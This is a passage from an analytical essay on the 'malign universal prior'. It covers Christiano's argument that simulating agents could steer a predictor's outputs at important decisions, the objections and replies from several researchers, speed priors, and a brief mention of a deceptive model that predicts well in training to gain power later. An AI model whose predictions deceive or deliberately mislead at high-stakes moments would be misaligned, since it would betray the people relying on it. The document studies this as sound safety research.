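Leuenberger also dismisses Eray Özkural's estimate of 2^(-99,000) for the probability of the simulation hypothesis, which is based on the complexity of the simulator's initial state. Dai's accounting suggests that the estimate is wrong because a program doesn't have to spell out a simulator who evolves from simple laws. But Leuenberger offers no alternative figure. Finding s and r would require efficient ways to approximate them, which Leuenberger thinks would take a new line of research drawing on physics, computer science and neurophysiology.

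### When the number of copies drops out

*Law without law* (Müller, 2019) leaves copies of the observer out of the calculation. In this theory, an observer is a string of bits that encodes all its memories and present observations. A version of the universal prior determines what the observer will see next. This is a law of nature, so it holds whatever the observer believes. All exact copies of you have the same string, so it is meaningless to ask which of them you are, and you can only ask what you will observe next.

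Müller applies this to Boltzmann brains, which form by chance in a sufficiently large universe and soon fall apart. Suppose Bob lives on an ordinary planet, and 10^90 Boltzmann brains have exactly his memories. Bob should expect an ordinary next moment, although if he went by the number of copies, he would expect his experience to dissolve into chaos at any moment. This is because the program that finds him on his planet has far more weight than those that find his memories in a Boltzmann brain. A short program that searches the universe for anything like an observer would almost never come across exactly Bob's memories. A program that searches for those memories in particular has to contain a description of them, so it can't be the shortest way to produce them.

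This argument doesn't rule out simulations. Boltzmann brains are hard to locate because chance alone determines where they are. Simulators could keep their machines in an orderly archive, where a short pointer might identify the right one without containing any of the data.

Müller's conclusions about simulated observers depend on whether information can enter the simulation. In a closed simulation, none does after the start, except perhaps random numbers. The simulated world then has a short description that doesn't mention the simulators, and this description exists mathematically whether or not anybody runs it. Müller concludes that starting the simulation doesn't bring its inhabitants into existence and that stopping it doesn't end their experience. Müller repeats the claim about stopping in *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026) and argues that we should trust such predictions because the theory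 also predicts a world with simple laws, like the one we see. But other theories fit that world equally well, so our observations don't show that Müller is right about simulations.

A predictor that uses the universal prior can reach a similar result without this metaphysics. If a simulation is closed, a program that computes the simulated world directly produces exactly the same data as one that computes it by way of the simulators' universe, for as long as the simulation runs. The direct program gets more weight if it is shorter, but the predictions are the same either way.

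In an open simulation, the simulators send information in, for example by talking to the people inside or by changing what happens to them. Over time, the shortest description of what a simulated observer sees has to include at least part of the simulators' world, and their choices affect what the observer should expect. A predictor needs a lot of data before this happens. With only 100 bits of data, it can describe them outright in little more than 100 bits, so an 800-bit hypothesis about a universe has almost no weight, with or without simulators. A predictor trained on much of the internet has trillions of bits, enough to support very long hypotheses of both kinds.

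## Could those who run simulations influence a predictor's output?

We have so far assumed that the simulators don't care what anyone predicts. Paul Christiano dropped that assumption in a 2016 blog post and argued that the universal prior is "malign". On this view, much of its weight may belong to programs that contain agents with their own goals, who use the prior to influence whoever relies on it.

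### Christiano's argument

1. A short program can compute a simple universe in which life evolves. Given enough time, intelligent agents spread and come to control most of it.
2. Some of these agents work out their physics completely and discover that a very short program could compute their universe. Programs like that have a lot of weight in the universal prior, so what the agents do affects its predictions.
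3. The agents work out which places in their universe a short pointer would be likely to pick out, and they take control of those places.
4. They simulate other universes and look for people who use the universal prior to make important decisions, preferably a version of it that gives the agents' own universe a lot of weight.
5. They pick one of these cases and write out exactly the data that the predictor there receives. Any program that computes the agents' universe and reads from the right place now fits those data.
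6. They go on predicting correctly until an important decision comes up. Then they write whatever continuation would lead to the decision they want.

The agents only arrange things in their own universe and never send a signal to the other one. A predictor in that other universe includes the result among its hypotheses because it weighs every program that fits its data.

Xu gives an example in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* in which we are the agents. One program in the universal prior simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, outputs a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. We could choose that program's output by moving iron around, but this would barely influence the prior, because the program is long and so has hardly any weight. Agents who understood their own universe would look for places that are easier to specify, such as a cell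 in the Game of Life that was live at the very start. They could also write to many places at once.

The agents would do this to gain resources or influence in other universes. In Xu's most extreme case, people consult the predictor about which program to write and run next, and the agents get them to write one that recreates the agents.

Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then goes wrong doesn't have to specify when to go wrong, because the agents decide that for themselves. This answers the objection that such a program would be longer than one that just predicts well. The earlier hypothesis of a break on day 1,000 had to share its weight with breaks on every other possible day. If agents choose the day, the breaks cluster around important decisions, and each of those breaks gets a larger share of the weight.

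If only one such civilisation in 1,000 would choose to carry out the plan, the programs in which it happens have a thousandth of the weight, a penalty of about 10 bits. Christiano considers this penalty small.

### The anthropic update

Going through the agents' universe adds length to a program, but Christiano argues that the program could still be shorter overall than a direct one, because it needs less information to pick out the right data stream. This argument is known as the anthropic update. A direct program has to single out one stream from everything in our universe, including the insides of stars and clouds of dust. The agents output only streams that somebody uses to make important decisions, so they choose from a far shorter list.

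Suppose, as before, that our universe takes 500 bits to describe and the pointer to our data takes 300. Suppose also that our universe contains about a thousand important predictors. If the agents pick one of them at random, they have a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking ours, which costs 10 bits instead of 300. All the figures in this table are invented:

| | Direct program | Program that goes through the agents |
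|---|---|---|
| The agents' universe, and a pointer to what they write | none | 200 bits |
| The chance that they try this at all | none | 10 bits |
| Our universe | 500 bits | 500 bits |
| Our data stream | 300 bits | 10 bits |
| Total | 800 bits | 720 bits |

The detour adds 210 bits and saves 290. The agents' version is therefore 80 bits shorter, which gives it about 10^24 times the weight of the direct program. (The table charges the agents the full 500 bits for picking our universe. They would probably need fewer, because they can skip every universe that has no important predictors in it.)

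The agents can save more bits by ignoring predictors whose universal machine gives the agents' universe a long description.

### How soft the numbers are

Xu estimates how many bytes it takes to describe a universe with agents in it. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have written the Game of Life in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu uses the lowest figure, reasoning that the agents would target predictors whose machines suit them. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square and 2 bytes for a rule such as "read this cell every so many steps". The total is 16 bytes, though Xu considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable.

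The 8 bytes are a guess. The smallest pattern in the Game of Life that grows forever has 10 cells, and a close relative of the game has a 12-cell pattern that copies itself, but nobody has found a small pattern that leads to intelligent life. Using the 6-byte version helps the agents only if the predictor they want to influence runs on a machine like that.

The result varies greatly across Xu's range of 10 to 1,000 bytes, or 80 to 8,000 bits. If the agents' universe and pointer took 80 bits in the first row of the table, the agents' program would be 200 bits shorter than the direct one. If they took 8,000 bits, it would be 7,720 bits longer and have negligible weight. The two programs would be equally long at 280 bits, or 35 bytes.

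For the anthropic update, Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable version of the prior. Agents who ignore the others can therefore give the suitable ones a million to a billion times as much weight. Xu adds a factor of 1,000 by assuming that one decision in 1,000 is important. Together, these factors amount to 30 to 40 bits, less than half of even the lowest estimate for specifying the agents' universe. The argument therefore also needs the much larger reduction in the bits used for the pointer. Christiano's guess for the bits needed to specify the agents is lower than Xu's. He thinks it plausible that they start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the prior's weight, which would mean no more than 20 to 30 bits.

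Xu also estimates that the predictor's data will include at least a megabyte showing that someone is using this version of the prior for an important decision. Xu infers that any program that fits the data must be at least a million bytes long, so the thousand bytes needed to describe the agents' universe hardly matter. But a short program can produce a megabyte of data. Even if the programs were that long, the agents' program would still have to be shorter than the direct one, and greater total length doesn't make that more likely. Xu admits that this part of the reasoning may be backwards.

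### Why am I the Holy One?

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, thinks Xu is wrong to blame the strangeness of the universal prior, and argues this with a story in a review under Xu's post. You wake up in a chalk circle with no memories. Seven wizards greet you as the Holy One, whom they have summoned to save their world from monsters. You are far more intelligent than they are, and you soon understand the simple laws of their world. The only thing that still puzzles you is why you are the Holy One and not a wizard, a milkmaid or some water in the Western Sea.

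You therefore study which universes produce civilisations and what those civilisations tend to do, a subject Kosoy calls metacosmology. You find that many simple universes contain civilisations that would simulate a world like this one. They would simulate it from the Holy One's point of view, because they want to influence the Holy One's decisions. The simulation hypothesis explains very well why you are the Holy One, though it doesn't help explain the laws of magic. So you stop serving the wizards and start serving the simulators, or you begin to expect the simulators to alter the world.

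In Kosoy's terms, you are a "cartesian" reasoner, meaning your hypotheses are directly about your own observations. Such hypotheses need a pointer, which Kosoy calls "bridge rules", and simulation hypotheses have an advantage because they need fewer bits to specify these rules.

Kosoy concludes that any system is open to this influence if it prefers simple explanations, is cartesian, and can reason well enough to do metacosmology. A powerful system needs the preference for simple explanations, and Kosoy thinks it would be dangerous to count on the system being too weak for metacosmology. The remaining option is to change the cartesian hypotheses. Without bridge rules, malign hypotheses could still exist, but they would lose their enormous advantage over the true one.

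A commenter objected that Kosoy, an intelligent general reasoner, doesn't believe the simulators' story, so it is unclear why an intelligent machine would. Kosoy replied that nobody has worked out metacosmology yet, and that it might explain things that nothing else does, such as the exact values of physical constants. Kosoy added that how convincing the story is depends on who hears it. A milkmaid has less reason to believe it than the Holy One, because simulators would have little reason to target a milkmaid.

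*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* describes how Wyeth, at first a sceptic, came to a similar diagnosis. Wyeth used to think that the universal prior was correct, so if it gave a high probability to simulators who will interfere, we should too, and nobody had attacked anything. Wyeth changed position, at least in part, after talking to other researchers at a conference. Nothing in Solomonoff induction favours the hypothesis that its data come from a computer that makes predictions over the hypothesis that they come from, say, the middle of a star. We know better, because anything that makes predictions about our universe must be part of it. The direct program needs extra bits to encode this fact, whereas the agents' program needs almost none, because the agents simulate only decision-makers.

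Wyeth compares the argument to an old one for the existence of God, in which it is surprising that I am a thinking being and not a rock, so perhaps another thinking being made the universe and takes a personal interest in me. Solomonoff induction gives this sort of argument more weight than we might, because it treats my being a thinking being as a surprise that needs explaining.

Even so, Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". The agents would have to care a lot about what happens in universes they can never visit, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. They might also have to coordinate with rivals in other universes, and the predictor would have to be able to reason about all of them.

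### Can the agents find the output?

Michael Cohen, another safety researcher, disputes the third step. In the usual picture of a universal machine, the agents exist on the work tapes, where the machine does its calculations. The machine writes its predictions on a separate output tape, which never affects the work tapes. The agents therefore have no evidence about which of their acts affect the output, and for every machine that writes a 1 in a given situation, an equally short one writes a 0.

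Cohen illustrates this with a small machine that has ten internal states and reads one bit from each of three tapes, so it can be in 80 situations. In each one it might write a 0, a 1 or nothing. That gives 3^80 (about 10^38) possible output rules, and the agents can't tell which one applies, however intelligent they are.

Cohen also doubts that they could confine their efforts to a few conspicuous places. If the output came from somewhere that simple, a much simpler machine could probably have produced it. Agents who suppose that their universe has a lot of weight should therefore expect the output to depend on its most complicated features, such as the course of their whole civilisation. Controlling those would take a lot of resources. If they believe that their universe keeps running only because its output has been right so far, they should also expect one deliberate error to end their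 universe and kill them.

Christiano replies that the agents don't need to know the output rule. Suppose they want a predictor that has seen 0110 to expect a 1 next, so they write 01101 in pulses of light. Some programs that compute their universe will read the pulses with 0 and 1 swapped and output 10010. The predictor rules these programs out because their first bit doesn't match its data, so they don't affect its prediction of the fifth. The only programs left are those that read the message as the agents intended.

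I think this answers the point about symmetry well, but it leaves open how much weight the surviving programs have. Christiano compares them with programs that read an ordinary camera on Earth. The camera's data are patterns of magnetism on a hard drive moving through space, and nobody designed them to be easy for a short program to find. Agents in the Game of Life could write their message in a single cell over consecutive steps, or make a huge number of copies. Programs would still read the message very rarely, but they would read an ordinary camera's data far more rarely. Christiano also denies that an error would be suicide for the agents, because the same universe appears in infinitely many programs, which read from different places, and the agents don't depend on any one of them.

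Cohen has a further objection, which this reply doesn't answer. If considering only important predictors saves so many bits, a program could do so directly, without any agents. It would list the data streams that people use for important decisions and weight them by the universal prior. This program would get the full benefit of the anthropic update, and it would contain no one with a reason to deviate. Christiano thinks the program would be too long, because describing a universal prior in its own language is usually harder than describing a simple universe. Cohen answers that the agents' universe also has to support computers, so both programs have that kind of added length.

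In their discussion, Cohen roughly estimated the route through the agents at 96 bits, including 20 for the chance that they would try to influence anyone, and the direct route at 30 bits. These estimates would give the harmless program 2^66 times the weight of the malign one. But some of the individual estimates had ranges of more than 80 bits, and Christiano thought it extremely likely that the malign program would have more weight. In his view, for any program that searches for important predictors, there is a simpler one that searches for something agents could build on purpose, such as a beacon.

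*Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (nostalgebraist, 2024) objects to the fourth step instead. It argues that no program can compute the universal prior, so the agents can't simulate anyone who uses it and can only look for people who use some approximation.

### Errors that fit within the bound

John Wentworth, who also works on AI safety, starts from the dominance bound, which limits how far the universal prior can fall behind any computable predictor. He argues that, with enough data, the agents can have no lasting influence in any computable world, because they lose their influence whenever they use it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, cite a similar limit on outright mistakes. If a deterministic program generates the data, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the length of the shortest such program.

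These guarantees are conditional. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), for example, proves that predictions become accurate if the data come from a computable source. Wentworth points out that this assumption fails if the world contains the predictor or reacts to its predictions, because the universal prior isn't computable. That would include nearly every case in which people act on the predictions. Wentworth therefore sees the malign agents as a symptom of a known problem, which is that Solomonoff induction works badly in worlds that contain it, and expects the agents to stop being a problem once someone fixes that.

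Christiano replies that the agents can save their errors for important decisions on which nobody ever gets feedback. Suppose people ask what would happen if they adopted plan A, are told it would be a disaster, and adopt plan B instead. No observation will ever show that the prediction was false, so the agents lose nothing by making it.

Some errors can occur even when there is feedback. With the 800-bit direct program from the table, the bound allows 80 confident errors that each add 10 bits of loss. The guarantee offers little protection if even one of them occurs at a decision that can't be reversed.

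Commenters under Wyeth's post had the same disagreement about a version of Solomonoff induction that limits the length and running time of its programs. One relied on the bound, which also holds for this version. Another replied that a program with goals can wait any length of time before making its one false prediction, and offered to pay perhaps $400 for a post explaining how the bound rules this out.

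But waiting uses up the agents' lead. Suppose they have the 80-bit lead from the table and deviate with probability one half at every important decision. Each time they don't deviate, they lose half their weight, so after 80 such decisions they have no more weight than the direct program. Wei Dai suggests that they could avoid this by abandoning each simulation soon after they interfere with it and starting a new one from an undisturbed copy. Wyeth replies that the moments worth interfering with must have short descriptions. Because the number of short descriptions is limited, these moments become rarer, and the predictor should eventually learn that nobody will interfere. But Wyeth accepts that this could take many years.

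In the discussion that followed, Wentworth agreed that the problem was better described as one of feedback, since people can train errors away only if they can tell which predictions are right. Christiano agreed that the malign prior is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases. It becomes a danger when a predictor is much weaker than the agents in its own hypotheses, and he thinks we should avoid that situation for other reasons too.

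### When the agents disagree

Agents in different universes will want different things, so their efforts to influence the predictor might cancel out. They could also foresee this and decide not to try, especially since simulating other universes in enough detail would take a great deal of computing. They might prefer to use that computing for something they value directly, such as simulating happy copies of themselves.

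Xu replies that equal and opposite influence is unlikely, because a single simple universe may dominate any one version of the prior, and few simulators in other universes will care about the same decision. If simulators in 100 equally simple universes did compete for one decision, those in each universe could act with a probability of 1% and get a hundredth of the benefit on average. They might also compromise by predicting what the others would accept, even though they can never communicate.

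Christiano adds that competition can't deter all the agents. If hardly anyone tries to influence the prior, those who do will gain a lot, which gives others a reason to join in. The gains become too small to bother with only when agents already control most of the weight. This assumes that the effort takes few resources compared with what the agents might gain, and Christiano concedes that how much it takes is a complicated question. Exact simulations of another world's history could require a great deal of computation.

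### The oracle and the farmer

David Matolcsi believes that the argument doesn't need the universal prior. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) describes a scenario in which humanity has built a superintelligent oracle that always tries to give an honest prediction. During a territorial dispute with a neighbouring alien civilisation, people ask the oracle how likely their President is to be satisfied with the outcome in ten years, first if they go to war and then if they give in.

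War is the better choice by any ordinary calculation, because humanity would almost certainly win and the aliens' demands are unjust. But the oracle also considers that it might be in a simulation. A short simulation that contains only an oracle and its observations takes little compute, so there could be millions of them for every real decision of this importance. The oracle therefore concludes that it is probably in one.

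The oracle then works out who would run the simulations. Their most likely purpose is to influence real oracles that reason in this way. Human values happen to be rarer than the aliens' values among the civilisations the oracle can imagine, so the simulators probably favour the aliens. They would show the oracle a satisfied President if it recommended giving in and a dissatisfied one if it recommended war, so the oracle honestly predicts that giving in will turn out better.

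This version requires only many simulations that each take little compute, and their creators could live in a universe much like ours. In an infinite universe, however, the oracle can't just count simulations. Weighting them by description length leads back to the universal prior, which is why Matolcsi calls Christiano's argument a special case.

The weakest part of the story is the oracle's guess about what the simulators want. A commenter argued that the simulation hypothesis is compatible with everything, so it reveals nothing about the simulators. Simulators with almost any values would find computing power useful, so their having it is no clue to their values. Matolcsi replied that a superintelligence able to run its own simulations would learn at least something about which values are common, and that even a little information is enough. All simulators would also share an interest in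 our handing power to an AI whose job is to find out what they want and do it.

The objection is weaker against Christiano's version. An ideal predictor with the universal prior doesn't have to infer anyone's values, because it runs every program and so computes what the agents in it write. A real oracle can't run every program, and if it can't predict what the simulators want, the kinds of interference it expects will push its output in different directions and mostly cancel out.

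Matolcsi thinks people's main mistake was asking for a probability. Suppose the odds are a million to one in favor of the decision being simulated, but a real decision would affect a trillion times as much. The real case then matters a million times more than all the simulated ones together, and people should choose as if they were in it. The oracle's answer doesn't account for this because nobody asked about the stakes. Matolcsi also agrees that ordinary training wouldn't produce such an oracle, and expects that none of this will matter in practice for some time.

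The oracle and the people who rely on it may also have different evidence. When humanity gives in, a poor farmer on the border asks the oracle why it has handed them all over to their enemies, and it explains about the simulations. The farmer objects that nobody who only wanted to influence oracles would simulate a farmer's life in such detail, so they must be in the real world or in a full simulation run for another reason. The oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed, but its only evidence of the farmer is the one sentence it has just heard.

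The oracle and the farmer can disagree without either making a mistake. Suppose both know that there are a million oracle-only simulations for every real world, and no other simulations. The oracle can't tell its own data from simulated data, so it should put the odds at a million to one in favor of being in a simulation. The farmer remembers a whole life on the border, and no one in an oracle-only simulation has such memories, so the farmer should be certain that the world is real. The farmer can't convince the oracle by telling it this, because simulators can produce the same words without simulating a farmer.

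## Does limited computing power remove simulation hypotheses?

The universal prior doesn't depend on a program's running time, so it can favour programs that compute whole universes. A real predictor couldn't run these programs, so it has to use a substitute for the prior. The two obvious options are to penalise programs for their running time or to stop them at a time limit.

### Charging for time

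Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior in 2002. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, bases it on the postulate that the total prior probability of everything that takes longer than t to compute should be at most about 1/t. Schmidhuber reasons that if a machine computes our world, it probably has limited resources too.

*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) pictures a monkey typing at random. Under the universal prior, the monkey only has to type the program. Under the speed prior, it must first type a time budget, and a program that overruns the budget outputs nothing. In Schmidhuber's version, a budget of i bits gives a program of L bits 2^(i - L) steps. A program that needs T steps therefore needs a budget of L + log2(T) bits, and the monkey still has to type the L bits of the program afterwards. So the length counts twice:

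weight = 2^(-2L) / T, up to a constant factor

*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) derives this formula and proposes a variant, 2^(-L) / T, in which the length counts once. In both versions, doubling the running time halves the weight, a penalty of one bit.

The table compares three programs whose output so far matches the data exactly. The lengths of the second and third come from the earlier example of agents who simulate important predictors. All the figures are invented.

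| Program | Length | Steps | Cost in the variant | Cost in Schmidhuber's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fast approximation | 1,000 bits | 10^12 (40 bits) | 1,040 bits | 2,040 bits |
| Our universe, computed exactly | 800 bits | 10^120 (399 bits) | 1,199 bits | 1,999 bits |
| The simulators' universe, with ours inside it | 720 bits | 10^130 (432 bits) | 1,152 bits | 1,872 bits |

The universal prior would favour the simulators' universe over ours by 80 bits and over the approximation by 280 bits. In the variant, the approximation leads by 112 bits, and both universes have negligible weight. But in Schmidhuber's version the simulators' universe leads again, because doubling the penalty for length matters more here than the penalty for time.

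A time penalty of this kind is mild. Going from a trillion steps to 10^130 adds 392 bits, equivalent to 49 letters of text. If the fast approximation needed 1,200 bits instead of 1,000, it would lose in the variant as well. The penalty also does little to favour exact physics over simulators. Computing our universe inside another one takes longer than computing it directly, but in the example even a ten-billion-fold slowdown adds only 33 bits. Mark Xu also doubts that limits on computing penalise universes with simulators more than other hypotheses.

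More data doesn't necessarily rule out slow programs. According to *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, only continuations with fast programs stay probable in the long run. Filan and colleagues prove a similar result for their variant, but only for programs whose running time grows faster than that of the best program. If a universe takes a fixed number of steps for each new bit of data, it can always be 10^100 times slower than the approximation, and the penalty for that slowness will never exceed about 332 bits.

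When the penalty does count against simulation hypotheses, it also counts against good physical theories. Schmidhuber accepts this and draws predictions from it. He predicts that large-scale quantum computers will not work well, because simulating them would take too much computing, and that the apparently random decay of neutrons must come from some fast program that generates random-looking numbers. He also predicts that the chance of our universe lasting 2^n times as long as it already has is at most 2^(-n). A predictor with this prior would assign a lower probability to a physical theory simply because its consequences take a lot of computing to work out.

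The speed prior is also impractical. Filan and colleagues show that computing either version takes more than polynomial time in general, so it soon becomes unmanageable as the data grow. The guarantee for their variant is also weaker than the universal prior's. If a reasonably fast deterministic program produces the data, the variant's total number of mistakes may keep growing, though no faster than the logarithm of the amount of data. This allows the rare, late mistakes that simulators would want.

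### Refusing to run slow programs

The blunter substitute includes only programs up to a maximum length that finish within a maximum time. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives error bounds for a scheme of this type. One version treats every N-bit string as a program and gives each string equal weight. If a program reads only L bits, every string that starts with those bits runs the same program. These strings make up a fraction 2^(-L) of the total, so shorter programs still get more weight.

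The dominance bound still holds when computing power is limited, because Sterkenburg's proof works for any pool of predictors. The predictor's loss is at most L bits more than an L-bit program's. But this guarantee applies only to programs in the pool. If the limit is 10^15 steps, the pool contains neither of the universes in the table, and more data can't add them.

A commenter under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* objected that such a limit will usually exclude our own universe, which is extremely inefficient to compute. The commenter said the remaining hypotheses would be whatever programs happened to work, rather than theories of the world in the usual sense, so it's hard to know how they will behave in new situations. The proposal's defender was happy with that, replying that most of science outside particle physics consists of finding approximations that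 take little computation, and that the aim was only to predict well.

### nostalgebraist's objection

In objecting to Christiano's argument, the writer nostalgebraist first argues that agents in a computable universe can't simulate anyone who uses the real universal prior. They can only look for people who use a substitute, and they then have to influence that substitute.

Any practical substitute for the universal prior has to return answers in a reasonable time, so it will favour fast programs. But the agents' universe is slow to simulate, because a program has to compute billions of years of empty space and irrelevant galaxies before anyone in it does anything useful. The agents can therefore influence the universal prior, which they can't calculate, but have almost no influence over a practical substitute that they could calculate.

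The agents also face a timing problem if they simulate a predictor that does take their universe seriously. That predictor must be running their universe as one of its hypotheses, so their simulation contains copies of the agents running a further simulation, and so on. Each level runs more slowly than the one above, so by the time the simulated predictor reads the agents' message, the agents are long past the moment when they sent it. They might guess where the predictor will look next, since it will probably look where it looked before. Working out what they want it to read would be much harder, because they would have to forecast the distant future of another world without simulating it.

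Both points reflect a general doubt about whether one member of a collection can steer a search through that collection. If the agents understand the whole search well enough to control it, the search seems unnecessary, because one could ask them what it would find. The argument depends on a gap between the power required to carry out the search and the power required to predict it.

The doubt also applies to computable versions of the universal prior. Running every 100-bit program for up to 10^15 steps could take about 10^45 steps in total. No single program has enough steps to repeat the whole calculation, so none can contain agents who find out what the predictor will do by running it.

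### A cheaper algorithm than the search

Another commenter replied that such gaps are common. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how ministers will decide whom to trust, and exploit this, without building a second government and hiring nine more experts. A hypothesis only has to use less computation than the search that contains it, and many problems have solutions that differ enormously in how much computation they require.

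*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) supports this with a bound for a universal solver, which tries all programs in a fair order. The solver may take up to 2^L times as long as the best program of L bits, or about a trillion times as long for a 40-bit program. Experience narrows the gap, because a solver that can reuse parts of old solutions can describe the right program in fewer bits. The commenter accepted that a perfectly efficient predictor would have no gap and so no problem, but doubted that people will build one.

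The commenter also defended idealisations by comparing them to worst-case running time. Computer scientists find this measure of algorithms useful even though it's sometimes far too pessimistic, because they learn when it misleads and correct for it. On this view, we can assume that capable agents would find a good approximation to the predictor they care about, even if we can't tell which approximation it would be.

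nostalgebraist answered that some idealisations fail completely. In many problems in physics, a very small effect makes a very small difference, and one can safely leave it out. But if one leaves out the tiny friction within air, one also loses the thin layer of slow air next to an aircraft's wing, and the forces on the wing come out wrong. The same could be true here. In the ideal case, the universal prior contains agents who can consult that same prior. With approximations, the agents contain a rougher version, which contains agents with a still rougher one. What happens at the top depends on the whole series, and nobody has worked out where it leads.

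The commenter thought rough inner models are often good enough. For example, some chess programs play well by evaluating each position with random moves played to the end of the game. A third participant raised a different problem, which arises if the agents can see a forecast of their own message. If they always do the opposite, the only consistent forecast is an even split, which gives them no control. If they always do what the forecast predicts, many forecasts are consistent and nothing determines which one is made. The commenter replied that this could still leave a lot of information in the message, since narrowing 2^100 possible messages down to two settles 99 bits.

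These replies show that a gap is possible in principle, but not that a real predictor's hypotheses are likely to include an evolved civilisation. To fit within the predictor's limits, a program would have to run a universe from its beginning until intelligent life appears and outwits the predictor, using less computing power than the predictor does. A program that contains a clever reasoner from the start doesn't need to run that history, but it needs extra bits to describe the reasoner.

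### Reasoning about simulators without running them

The predictors discussed so far consider simulators only by computing them. A person can instead read Bostrom's paper, think for an hour or so, and reach the one-sentence conclusion that they are probably simulated, without computing any universes.

Christiano argued that a predictor that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself uses its resources poorly, since it could have used them to be that smart. Vanessa Kosoy replied that the predictor reasons about which civilisations are likely to exist and what they would want, without running the simulators. Christiano agreed that this is less wasteful, but it still seemed to him a worse way to learn about the world than learning directly whatever the simulators know.

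Kosoy therefore thinks the use of Solomonoff induction in these discussions is misleading. Solomonoff induction can run every program, which makes the problem look like a result of unlimited computing power. In Kosoy's view, speed priors and neural networks also have the problem if they prefer simple explanations, are cartesian and can do metacosmology, none of which requires simulating a universe.

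In a pool of limited programs, however, the claim "I am simulated" has no weight of its own because it is not a program. It can enter only as a belief of a program that reasons, and that program keeps its weight only while it predicts well. The program for the simulators' universe in the table was short because it left the laws of that universe to produce all the details. A program that reasons about simulators has to contain the ability to reason, which requires a lot of extra code unless it already needs that ability to predict its data.

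A search with limited computing power may well still reach simulation hypotheses, by finding a program that is itself a general learner. Two commenters under *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* disagreed about whether this would happen. One thought it would not, because a learner that arrives at the right model should take more bits to describe than the model alone. The other replied that a moderately complex world can easily take more bits to describe than a learner. According to *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a penalty on computation time may select fast learners that themselves favour the simplest solutions. The preference for simplicity would then return inside the learner, along with whatever the learner concludes about simulations.

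### When the claim would change a prediction

A belief in simulators affects the output only if it implies something different about the next observation. Suppose the ordinary hypothesis gives a certain word a probability of 0.1%. The predictor is 1% confident that it is simulated, and thinks that simulators would intervene at this point with a probability of 1%. If they did, the word would have a probability of 50%. The average is

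0.9999 × 0.1% + 0.0001 × 50% ≈ 0.105%

which is hardly a change. If the predictor is instead 90% confident that it is simulated, and expects simulators to intervene here half the time, the word's probability rises to about 22.6%.

That jump also requires the predictor to know which word the simulators want. If it doesn't know and spreads the probability of an intervention evenly over 50,000 words, the word's probability falls from 0.1% to about 0.056%. All the likely words become a little over half as likely as before, and no single word gains much. Each time nothing unusual happens, allowing for an intervention also adds up to 0.86 bits to the predictor's loss, and the hypothesis that simulators often intervene becomes less probable.

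So the predictor would need a theory of what simulators want and when they act, and it would have to apply that theory within the time it has for each prediction. Such a theory could gain probability by explaining a physical constant, as Kosoy suggested, though nobody has one that predicts even a single digit. Suppose a theory implied a constant's value to ten digits, because simulators prefer worlds with that value, while the alternatives treated all ten digits as arbitrary. The match would provide about 33 bits of evidence, enough to raise a hypothesis from odds of one in a billion to odds of ten to one in its favour.

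## Would a network trained only to predict represent the simulation hypothesis?

Training a neural network starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them to lower the log loss on the training data, without a list of hypotheses to choose from. So whether the network comes to represent the simulation hypothesis depends on how doing so affects that loss. If it has no effect, the outcome depends on which solutions networks learn most easily.

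### What training rewards

A simulated data stream can look the same as an unsimulated one, so representing the simulation hypothesis doesn't improve a network's predictions on the training data, and it takes up some of the network's capacity.

But holding the hypothesis also costs very little. Suppose a network gives it a weight of 1%, and the hypothesis implies a 1% chance at each step that the text will dissolve into static. The network then reserves a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 for static, and all its other probabilities shrink to 0.9999 of what they would have been. Each uneventful step costs

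-log2(0.9999) ≈ 0.00014 bits

Raising the probability of one correct word from 50% to 51% saves about 0.029 bits, or 200 times as much.

A perfect optimiser would still remove the hypothesis, because 0.00014 bits on each of ten trillion tokens adds up to 1.4 billion bits. But real training relies on noisy estimates from small batches of text, and the pressure to remove the hypothesis weakens as its weight falls. At a weight of 0.01%, the penalty per token is only a hundredth as large. If the network predicts that simulators will intervene only after some very strange input, there is no penalty on ordinary text. Training therefore has little effect either way, and whether the network keeps the hypothesis depends mostly on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to learn some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

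Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove that a low average loss guarantees very little about rare cases. They start with an ideal Bayesian predictor of bits and make it slightly worse. Suppose only one sequence in a million begins with a certain string, and the altered predictor treats the 10,000 bits after that string as coin flips. Each of these predictions adds at most 1 bit of expected loss when the string appears, so the average loss per sequence rises by at most 0.01 bits. Yet if a source always begins with that string and then follows a fixed pattern, the predictor will still treat the next 10,000 bits as coin flips.

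Averaged over all sources, the extra error is about as small as the extra loss, but on a particular source it can be as large as the extra loss divided by that source's share of the training mixture, up to a constant factor. A network with an excellent average score could therefore predict almost anything after an input that was very rare in training. Suspiciously convenient inputs, which could greatly raise the probability of a simulation, are probably that rare.

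### The simplest camera

Hubinger and colleagues list nine things that a language model might be on the inside. They set four of them aside because they don't expect them to reach human-level ability:

- a loose collection of heuristics;
- a model of which tokens tend to follow which;
- a simulator that picks from a repertoire of human characters;
- an agent that pursues stand-ins for good prediction, such as correct grammar.

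That leaves an agent that minimises its loss, an agent that maximises its long-run accuracy, a deceptive agent that predicts well in training only to gain power later, a general inductor, and a predictor with a fixed physical camera.

All five need a good model of the world, so Hubinger and colleagues compare them by how much information it takes to specify their cameras. Besides knowing how people collected the training data, a predictor needs a rule for unfamiliar cases, such as an input that could have come from several data streams, or a world with no humans left to collect data. Many rules agree on all the training data but disagree about these cases.

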